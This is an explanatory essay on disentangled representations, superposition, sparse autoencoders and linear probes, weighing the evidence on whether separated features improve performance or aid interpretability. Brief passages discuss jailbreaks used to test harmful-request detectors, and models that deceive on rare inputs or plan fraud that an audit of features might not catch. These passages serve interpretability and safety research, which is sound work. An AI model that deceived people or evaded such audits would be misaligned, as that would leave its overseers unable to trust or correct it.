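# The value of separated, interpretable features apart from task performance

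## What are separated, interpretable features?

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called *representations*, and computes its output from them. Usually no single number in a representation stands for anything a person could name. Two lines of research have looked for representations with nameable parts, which can be called separated features. Disentangled representation learning, which grew out of a 2013 position paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, trains networks so that each number in a representation varies with one property of the data. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, searches an existing network's internal numbers for *monosemantic features*, patterns that each respond to one thing.

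Researchers hoped that separated features would improve models' performance and make the models easier to understand. The performance gains have been weak or mixed, so it is still unclear whether the features are worth having for understanding and control alone.

### Factors of variation

The things to separate are the *factors of variation*, the properties that differ from one image to the next. For *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) generated 737,280 simple black-and-white images, each 64 pixels square, with five such factors: shape, horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. Each image contains one heart, oval or square, in one of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations, and the set includes every combination. In colour photographs, colour would be another factor.

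Five values are enough to redraw any of these images, but the computer receives 4,096 pixel values. Together, the pixels contain all the information about size and position, but no single pixel gives the size. Enlarging the heart changes many pixels, and so does moving it.

Suppose a network compresses pictures of apples into two numbers. If the first number follows size and the second follows colour, a bigger apple changes only the first, and the pair is *disentangled*. If the first is instead size plus colour and the second is size minus colour, the pair is *entangled*. Simple arithmetic still recovers both factors, but you can't work out either factor from one number alone.

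In a disentangled representation, each coordinate is sensitive to one factor of variation and relatively insensitive to the others. This is more an intuition than a formal definition, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) noted in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no single formalisation was widely accepted. Higgins and colleagues pointed out that statistical independence between coordinates is not enough. Standard methods such as principal component analysis produce uncorrelated coordinates, each of which may still mix several factors.

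### Training for disentanglement: the β-VAE

The β-VAE is the best place to see how a training method can push a network towards separation. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two parts. An *encoder* maps an image $x$ to a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over a short list $z$ of "latent" coordinates. A *decoder* then tries to redraw the image from $z$. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

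The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution the encoder outputs departs from a fixed prior $p(z)$. Under this prior, each coordinate follows a bell curve and all coordinates are independent. Such a prior is *factorised*, meaning the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of its entries.

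If the encoder gave the same distribution for every image, exactly matching the prior, the penalty would be zero and $z$ would carry no information. The KL term therefore penalises information about the image, and β sets the weight of that penalty. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary VAE. Raising β forces a more efficient code and pushes harder towards independent coordinates. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that when the data come from independent factors, the most efficient code gives each factor its own coordinate.

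With β = 4 and ten latent coordinates, the β-VAE trained on the shapes came close to using one coordinate per factor. One coordinate followed horizontal position, another vertical position and a third size, but rotation took up two, which behaved like a sine and a cosine. In the ordinary VAE, nearly every coordinate mixed at least two factors.

As β increases, reconstructions get blurrier, and factors that alter only a few pixels can drop out of the representation. Past some point the coordinates can no longer represent all the factors separately, and the network entangles them again. The best value depends on the data. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the shapes and 250 for photographs of celebrities, choosing β by using some labels or by looking at the pictures. Locatello and colleagues later proved that unlabelled data alone, without further assumptions, cannot identify a disentangled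 representation.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers instead started with trained networks that nobody had designed to be readable. The obvious thing to inspect is the *neuron*, a single unit in a layer. A layer's *activations* are the numbers its units produce for a given input, so a neuron is one coordinate of that layer's representation.

Some neurons are *monosemantic*, meaning they respond to one recognisable thing, but many are *polysemantic* and respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples of polysemantic neurons. A neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser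 sends to a website) and Korean text, so an observer who knows only that it is active learns little about the text the model is processing.

One proposed explanation is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons. It assumes that a *feature*, such as "this text is in Korean", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and not necessarily to a single neuron. The further the activations extend along that direction, the stronger the feature. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but a space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes *superposition* as a network's use of that extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap a little.

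When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This false signal is called *interference*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why a network can often tolerate it. Three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, a reading along its own direction gives $t$ and readings along the other two give $-t/2$. A ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false readings, so all three strengths are recovered exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, the three directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were active.

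So superposition works well when features are *sparse*, meaning inactive on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks they trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented only the two most important. As the features became sparser, the networks began to represent more than two.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though people sometimes treat the two as the same thing. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two neurons each represent one feature, and the feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back undoes the mixing. This change of coordinates is not enough to separate features in superposition, which requires a list of more features than there are neurons.

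### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small, separate network that tries to produce this longer list. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector (the bias), $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on this input. The directions together form the *dictionary*. An encoder computes each $f_i(x)$ as a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU, so a feature is either off or positive. The SAE learns its weights and directions by minimising, on average over many activation vectors,

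$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The squared error keeps the sum close to the original vector. The second term is a sparsity penalty proportional to total feature activity, which pushes the SAE to explain each vector with few features. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the activities tiny and the directions long. The penalty also shrinks the activities of features that should be on. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes later designs that control sparsity in other ways, such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per input.

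Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the *tokens* (the words and word fragments that the model processes) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron in the layer behaved like this. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

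*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. It trained SAEs with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The weighted sums of active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

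The SAE's loss favours accurate and sparse sums but doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope the resulting features will be monosemantic, but they have to check that separately, for instance by reading the texts on which a feature is active. The 81% figure for Arabic script also suggests that monosemanticity comes in degrees and that features are usually least specific when they are weakly active.

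### Building separation in and extracting it afterwards

The β-VAE and the SAE are both autoencoders that add a penalty to a reconstruction objective in the hope that nameable parts will emerge. They now share vocabulary too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses "disentanglement" to mean converting polysemantic activations into monosemantic features. But the two methods make different assumptions about the data.

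Disentanglement research usually assumes a few important factors that are *dense*, meaning that every image of a shape has some size and some position. Ten coordinates were plenty for the shapes. Elhage and colleagues asked what happens when there are many features that are each rare and unimportant but matter a lot collectively. A language model may need to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, which almost no text mentions, and a huge number of equally obscure things. With more features than coordinates, the model can't give each feature its own coordinate unless it throws most of the features away. A good score on the older tests of disentanglement does not show whether a network uses superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) observes that those tests assess statistical independence, not the compression that defines superposition.

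β-VAEs and SAEs also differ in when they are trained to separate features. In a β-VAE, the penalty applies while the model itself is training, so it shapes what the model learns, and any loss of quality occurs in the model itself. Some interpretability researchers have also tried to build language models without superposition, which can reduce performance. Researchers train SAEs later, on recorded activations with the original model frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. This leaves the original model's outputs and accuracy unchanged.

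"Performance" therefore means different things in the two literatures. Researchers usually test a disentangled representation on a *downstream task*. They train the representation first, then measure how well a classifier can learn from it, or how few examples the classifier needs. For an SAE, they measure how well the extracted features serve some further purpose, compared with using the original activations directly. A poor SAE result is evidence about the features' usefulness as a tool, not about the quality of the model they came from.

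Reconstruction errors affect the model's output only when someone inserts the SAE into the model, so that later layers run on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. When Bricken and colleagues did this, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit for predicting text.

### Linear probes and steering

Two simple tools come up constantly in comparisons of this kind, and neither requires an SAE.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property. To build one for French text, a researcher collects passages labelled French or not French, records the activations $x$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w \cdot x + c$ is high for French and low otherwise. The researcher has to choose the property in advance, whereas an SAE learns features without labels. Researchers can also train a probe on the SAE's feature activities and compare it with a probe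 on the original activations to test directly whether separation helped.

A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A linear probe can also score poorly when the property is present in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features stored in opposite directions along a single line, so that the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. The best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, although a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare.

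*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the activation vector $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may come from an SAE, or simply from the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts.

With an SAE, the researcher usually fixes a feature's activity at a chosen value. If the feature's activity was $f_i$ and the new value is $f_i'$, the edited activation is

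$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i.$$

This form of the edit preserves the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error does not affect the result. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed activity, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Unlike a probe, such an experiment shows that changing the direction changes the output. It does not show whether the model relies on that direction without intervention, or whether a direction found without an SAE would have worked as well.

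## Does separating features improve performance?

There is a simple argument that separating features should improve performance. Suppose a classifier has to sort large apples from small ones. If one coordinate of the representation varies with size but not colour, the classifier only has to find that coordinate and choose a threshold. It should therefore need few training examples, a benefit called *sample efficiency*. It should also work on apples whose colours were absent from the training data. This is a case of *out-of-distribution generalization*, meaning accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data.

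Neither benefit has shown up reliably. Separated features have helped in some experiments, but they rarely beat well-configured simple methods, and some early gains turned out to have other explanations.

### Disentangled representations

Locatello and colleagues tested the claim about sample efficiency on more than 12,000 models. They combined six training methods, including the β-VAE, with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets. They then trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and divided the average accuracy with 100 training examples by the average accuracy with 10,000. A ratio near 1 means the classifiers were nearly as accurate with 100 examples as with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*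 (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) expanded the study to over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusion.

The number of models makes this evidence against disentanglement look stronger than it is. Method and penalty strength together explained only 59% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Locatello and colleagues warned that the result might change with models that separate factors more reliably. The ratio is also a crude measure, because a representation that is equally inaccurate with 100 and 10,000 examples scores a perfect 1.

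Reading off one factor at a time is also an easy task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a harder one, modelled on the Raven's matrices from IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Between one and three factors stay constant along each row (for example, every object in a row may be red), and the solver must choose the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 representations on single pictures, then trained ten reasoning networks on each representation, 3,600 in all.

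Here disentanglement seemed to speed up learning without raising final accuracy. During the first 20,000 training steps, networks that used more disentangled representations were more accurate, although the link was strong for some disentanglement scores and weak for others. By 100,000 steps the link had largely disappeared, and accuracy depended more on how well the representation could reconstruct the pictures. Even the "few-sample" stage used 640,000 puzzles (32 new ones at each of 20,000 steps), which is a lot by ordinary standards.

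In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024), Nai, Wen and colleagues offered a different explanation for the faster learning. They doubled the experiment to 720 representations and 7,200 reasoning networks. Half of the representations came from disentangling methods and half from BYOL, a general-purpose method that isn't designed to separate factors. The best BYOL representations did slightly better than the best disentangled ones. On pictures of 3D shapes, for example, one type of reasoning network reached 87.1% accuracy with the best BYOL representation and 84.8% with the best disentangled one, even though the BYOL representation had a disentanglement score of only 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the other.

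*Informativeness* predicted success better than disentanglement did. Nai and colleagues measured it by how accurately a linear model could recover the factors from the whole representation. They compared predictors using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Among the disentangling methods on 3D shapes, informativeness had a rank correlation of 0.91 with reasoning accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 0.62 for the most predictive disentanglement score. Representations that did well on that disentanglement score also tended to be informative. When Nai and colleagues compared representations of similar informativeness, the score's correlation with accuracy fell to 0.26 after 1,000 steps and 0.10 after 5,000, leaving a small benefit early in training. Informativeness was also the best predictor on a fairness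 task where earlier work had reported benefits from disentanglement.

It makes sense that informativeness would matter more. A neural network's first layer can learn to recover size and colour from their sum and difference, so the network loses very little by starting from the entangled pair.

The results on generalization were also mixed. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained over 2,000 models using 17 approaches. They tested the models on new combinations of familiar factor values, on values between those in the training data and on values outside the training range. For instance, a model trained on small and medium-sized objects might have to estimate the size of large ones. Performance generally dropped, and when the correct value was outside the training range, models tended to predict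 one within it.

Among the disentangling methods, more disentangled representations tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.63, though this varied between data sets and tests. But as a group these methods did worse on the unfamiliar images than ordinary networks trained directly on the labels, so someone who had the labels and only wanted accurate predictions would have had no reason to use disentangling.

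### Sparse autoencoders

In theory, SAEs could improve performance by making probes more reliable. If an SAE has a feature for the property someone wants to detect, a probe that reads a handful of features should be less likely to learn spurious patterns than one that reads thousands of mixed activations. The advantage should be greatest when training data are scarce or unreliable.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used the open-weight language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard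 classifiers trained on the original activations, ranging from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared performance with and without SAE probes among the available methods. For each task, they chose a method as a practitioner would, by its score on validation data, and then measured its performance on separate test data. Trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have overstated the benefit of SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

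They had expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions, so they made the conditions harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. For eight tasks, they also tested on a different kind of text than they trained on. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions.

One of the features responds to the phrase "living room" and detected it in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations, the AUC was only 0.64 because the feature does not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature was specific to a narrower property than the task required.

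The results also depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes on one data set. Their probes used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had so far used only the last token. Adopting the Anthropic approach raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the baselines could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

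In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a narrower test with a practical use. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests came with jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. For the out-of-distribution test, they took prompts from other sources, added jailbreaks the probes had not seen, and included harmless requests that look alarming.

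An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on this test. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new sources and jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs failed to capture some information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activations $x$, the score dropped by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 out of distribution. So testing an SAE only on familiar data can hide the loss of information that a task needs.

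This result contributed to the team's decision to cut back its SAE research, but the linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best tie with it. The team had also used SAE features to find accidental cues in the training data, such as questions appearing only in the harmless prompts. Removing these cues helped the linear probe as well.

### Where separation has helped

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found sizeable gains with images. They compared the features of an ordinary image network, SAE features extracted from that network, and the features of a similar network whose training pushed it towards sparse, monosemantic features from the start. A linear classifier then learned to sort images into 100 categories while the researchers replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

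| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Features trained to be sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

Zhang and colleagues found that separating features did not improve performance when the labels were correct, but the gain reached 13.7 percentage points when 90% of them were wrong. Performance also improved on images with added noise, and rose by 3.9 points when they fine-tuned a network on a tenth of the usual training data. They attribute these gains to well-separated features making it harder for a classifier to fit the noise.

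Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit under label noise, perhaps because their tasks were different. When 90% of labels are wrong but spread evenly over 99 other categories, the right label is still eleven times as common as any particular wrong one, so a classifier that avoids fitting the noise can still learn a lot. With only two categories, flipping half of the labels leaves nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues also used the same kind of linear classifier on every representation, and did not look for the best way to handle noise with the ordinary features. Stronger regularization, which discourages a classifier from fitting noise, might have given the ordinary features some of the same gain.

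SAE features may be more useful when nobody has labelled examples of what they want to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) examines this case, in which a detector is trained only on safe data and has to flag anything unusual. Moving one such detector, CVDD, to SAE features raised its mean AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. An ordinary probe can't do this job because it needs examples of both classes. An AUC of 0.806 is still modest, and anyone who can collect some unsafe examples should probably train a probe.

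The evidence shows no reliable advantage for separated features over strong, simple baselines, at least when labels for the property are available. Separated features may still help elsewhere, and the most promising cases seem to be those with very noisy labels or none.

### What perfect separation would do

All of these experiments used imperfectly separated features, so they don't show how well perfectly separated ones would work. Researchers who generate their own data can test this more directly, because they know the true factors and can give them to the network. When van Steenkiste and colleagues did this, the reasoning networks performed well after only a few training steps. Schott and colleagues tried a code that matched the true factors except for their order and sign. It gave almost perfect generalization, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no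 better than always guessing the average.

That second result is less impressive than it looks, because the code already contained the factors to be reported, even for images unlike any in the training data. The experiment did not test the hard part, which is building an encoder that produces such a code for unfamiliar images.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026) ran a more informative test, in which only the dictionary was perfect. They generated artificial activations from known features in superposition and kept some combinations of features out of the training data. If feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in training, a probe for feature 1 can learn to rely partly on feature 2, and will then fail when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead.

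Given the true dictionary, an algorithm that searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Many of the SAEs' learned directions were badly wrong, and using the search algorithm with the SAEs' dictionaries did not close the gap.

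There is a mathematical reason to expect a good dictionary to help. Suppose there are $n$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. Ignoring constants, a nonlinear method can recover them from about

$$k \log(n/k)$$

dimensions, while a linear method needs about

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log(n/k).$$

With a million features and 100 active, the nonlinear method requires roughly 920 dimensions and the linear one 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000, so a good sparse decoder could in principle recover features that linear probes cannot. Linear probes often do well anyway, presumably because they only have to detect one property in the combinations that occur in ordinary text.

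Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried learning the dictionary with an older, slower method. With up to 500 artificial features, it scored 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for linear probes, but with thousands of features it also failed. On eight text classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs. Better dictionaries improved the results, as expected, but the advantage over linear probes was only 0.2 percentage points. These tasks didn't test new combinations of concepts, where the benefit should be largest, and no public benchmark tests them for natural language.

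Another experiment with artificial activations suggests that the SAEs themselves are at fault, not just messy labels in real text. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes for known features had an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The best SAE design reached about 0.88.

Probing may also be a poor way to measure how well an SAE separates features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions that have some parts frozen at random values. When probes could use five features, the frozen versions were only 3–8% worse. If largely random features do nearly as well, a good or bad probing score is weak evidence of how well the features are separated.

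Even a perfect SAE might not outperform other methods on the tasks people care about. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues became less sure that they should expect any advantage. They had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own feature. If it depends on many concepts, a probe on a few features will miss some of them, even if those features are clean. A perfect SAE could also contain clean features for misleading cues, such as question marks, and a probe might rely on those just as easily.

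## Why might separated features matter if they improve no score?

Separated features could be worth having even if they never make a model or a probe more accurate. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The scores that researchers use to judge models leave out some things people care about.
2. People who can read and edit a model's internal parts can find or fix some of what the scores leave out.
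3. Two representations can earn the same score even though one is easier to read and edit, and separating features is what makes it easier.

Scores clearly don't measure everything. The claims about reading and editing also hold, but in a weaker form than some researchers hoped.

### What scores leave out

The usual measures of a model use only its predictions and the correct answers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, inferred that people who also ask for interpretability must want something these measures don't capture. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to raise productivity while respecting ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write ethics into the training objective.

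Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The data supported this because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. The pattern makes predictions more accurate on test data from the same source. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had protected them. A doctor who could see that asthma lowers the model's risk estimate would probably spot the problem at once.

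Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for interpretability comes from *incompleteness* in how people specify a problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about. Error bars don't account for considerations left out of the problem. For instance, designers may build a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. They also can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail.

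Not every model needs to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim think that software for sorting post or serving advertisements needs no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and validated the system well enough to trust it. Lipton points out that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy even if it isn't interpretable.

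Better metrics can also close some of the gaps, as Lipton acknowledges. Someone who knew how doctors had treated asthma could have designed a better test of the pneumonia model. The case for looking inside a model is therefore strongest when nobody has noticed the problem yet.

### Listing every feature

In an ambitious version of this case, Elhage and colleagues argued that someone who could list all of a model's features could make claims about what the model does not do, because the claims would cover every feature. That person could also look for "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody thought to test for.

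Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains why ordinary testing can't support such claims. Machine learning usually deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a claim like "a model will never lie" is about every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\text{error}(x)] \text{ is small} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \text{for every } x, \text{ the model does not lie.}$$

Tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a deceptive answer on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss it about 99% of the time. Testers may also draw their inputs from the wrong distribution. There are far too many possible inputs to check, but a model has a limited number of features, so a complete list of them might let researchers reason about all of its behaviour at once. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

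Superposition is the main obstacle to listing a model's features. If each feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would be enough. If the feature directions were at right angles, researchers could find one, remove it from the activations and look for the next. In superposition the directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of the others. This is why Elhage and colleagues treat superposition as a safety problem as well as a scientific puzzle.

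Elhage and colleagues caution that finding a "deception" feature doesn't show that a model deceives anyone, because a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. It can't follow a novel about a con man, for example, without some representation of lying. They suggest a subtler kind of claim, that the deception features play no part in certain *circuits*, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation together. To establish this, an auditor has to know what the model does with each feature as well as what the feature responds to.

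Current feature dictionaries are probably incomplete, and even a complete one would be hard to use. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 280 years of full-time work to read the 34 million features of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. Olah hopes that features fall into organised families, such as features for the same word in different languages, so that people can understand many at once. AI systems could also read the features, but someone would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

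*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that some features may be impossible to interpret one at a time. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, but the counter needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at which inputs activated it would struggle to work out its purpose. Some knowledge may have no feature at all. A network might move a chess knight correctly using a collection of heuristics, without any direction that represents the rule. If a model's tendency to deceive took this form, even a complete list of features would not contain it.

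*Critiques of Interpretability*, an overview from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features. For example, a model planning a fraud might use only features for ordinary things like bank transfers, deadlines and polite letters.

These objections make it very hard to guarantee that a model will never do something, but they matter much less for finding unknown problems. Although an incomplete list of features can't prove that a problem is absent, it can still reveal a suspicious feature, which researchers can then investigate with ordinary experiments. A linear probe can't do this because the researcher has to choose which property to look for first.

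Probing for a property chosen in advance can also mislead. Olah describes an image model with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, but not yet dog heads. A probe for dog heads would still succeed on that layer, because the parts together predict the head very well. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature.

The defensible version of the premise is that reading features can help people find problems they hadn't thought to test for, though how often it does is an empirical question. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but could not yet point to a clear success in AI safety. Potts would rely on extensive adversarial testing of a model's behaviour to assess its near-term risks, but would also invest in interpretability for the long term, partly because those tests will eventually start to fail.

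### Same accuracy, different edits

The remaining premise is that representations with the same score can differ in how easy they are to read and edit. A small example is enough to show this. Suppose a network describes an apple with two numbers, $s$ for size and $c$ for colour, where zero is average. It could store them in either of two ways:

$$\text{Code A} = (s,\; c) \qquad\qquad \text{Code B} = \left(\frac{s+c}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

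Code A is disentangled and code B is entangled. Rotating A's axes by 45 degrees and reversing one of them gives B, so the distances between apples are the same in both codes.

To sort large apples from small ones, a linear classifier on A reads the first coordinate. On B, it adds the two coordinates and divides by $\sqrt2$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{s+c}{\sqrt2} + \frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}\right) = s.$$

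The two classifiers give the same answer for every apple. Their weights, $(1, 0)$ and $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$, have the same length, so the standard penalty on squared weights is the same for both. A linear probe trained with that penalty will therefore learn the same predictions from the same examples, however few, so the two codes don't differ in accuracy or sample efficiency.

Testing the rest of the network can't distinguish code A from code B either. Elhage and colleagues explain that applying a linear transformation to a representation and its inverse to the weights that read it produces an identical model. If the next layer starts with a weighted sum, networks that use the two codes can therefore give the same output for every input.

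The difference appears when someone edits the codes. An apple with $s = c = 1$ is $(1, 1)$ in code A and $(\sqrt2, 0)$ in code B. Setting the first coordinate of A to zero gives $(0, 1)$, which removes the size and leaves the colour alone. Setting the first coordinate of B to zero gives $(0, 0)$, which removes both. For an apple with $s = 1$ and $c = 0$, the same edit to B leaves a size of ½ and a colour of −½, so it changes the colour even though the colour was average. B is also harder to read, because a first coordinate of $\sqrt2$ could mean $s = c = 1$, or $s = 2$ and $c = 0$.

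But B contains as much information as A, and someone who knows the right direction can edit it as cleanly. Subtracting $s$ times $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$ from code B leaves $(c/\sqrt2, -c/\sqrt2)$, which sets the size to zero and leaves the colour unchanged. Training a linear probe on labelled apples would reveal this direction.

So A's advantage mostly helps people who don't yet know what they are looking for. A gives them two coordinates to examine, while B gives them infinitely many directions and no hint about which ones matter. An SAE is supposed to solve this problem by supplying a list of directions. If it finds the right ones, it doesn't matter whether the network's own coordinates look like A or B.

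Some learning methods perform differently on the two codes. A decision tree splits the data on one coordinate at a time. It can separate large apples from small ones with a single split on A, but the boundary in B is diagonal, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of splits. A sparse probe limited to one coordinate also does worse on B. If size and colour are independent and follow the same bell curve, the first coordinate of B identifies larger-than-average apples with 75% accuracy, compared with 100% for A.

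Separated features matter for real data too. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that tree-based methods beat neural networks on ordinary tables, but that randomly rotating the data, which mixes the columns together, reversed the order. A standard fully connected network learns equally well from rotated and unrotated data, but in the worst case, any method with this property needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

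Separated coordinates can therefore reduce the amount of data needed for learning, but only if the learning method treats coordinates individually. Even then, imperfect features may not reduce it, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed with SAE probes.

The example also fits Nai and colleagues' finding that informativeness predicted success on reasoning tasks better than disentanglement did, because A and B are equally informative. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds a measure called *explicitness*, which is high when a simple predictor can recover the factors. Even perfect scores on informativeness and explicitness determine a code only up to an invertible linear transformation, so they can't distinguish A from B. The difference might still matter a lot to a person trying to read the coordinates.

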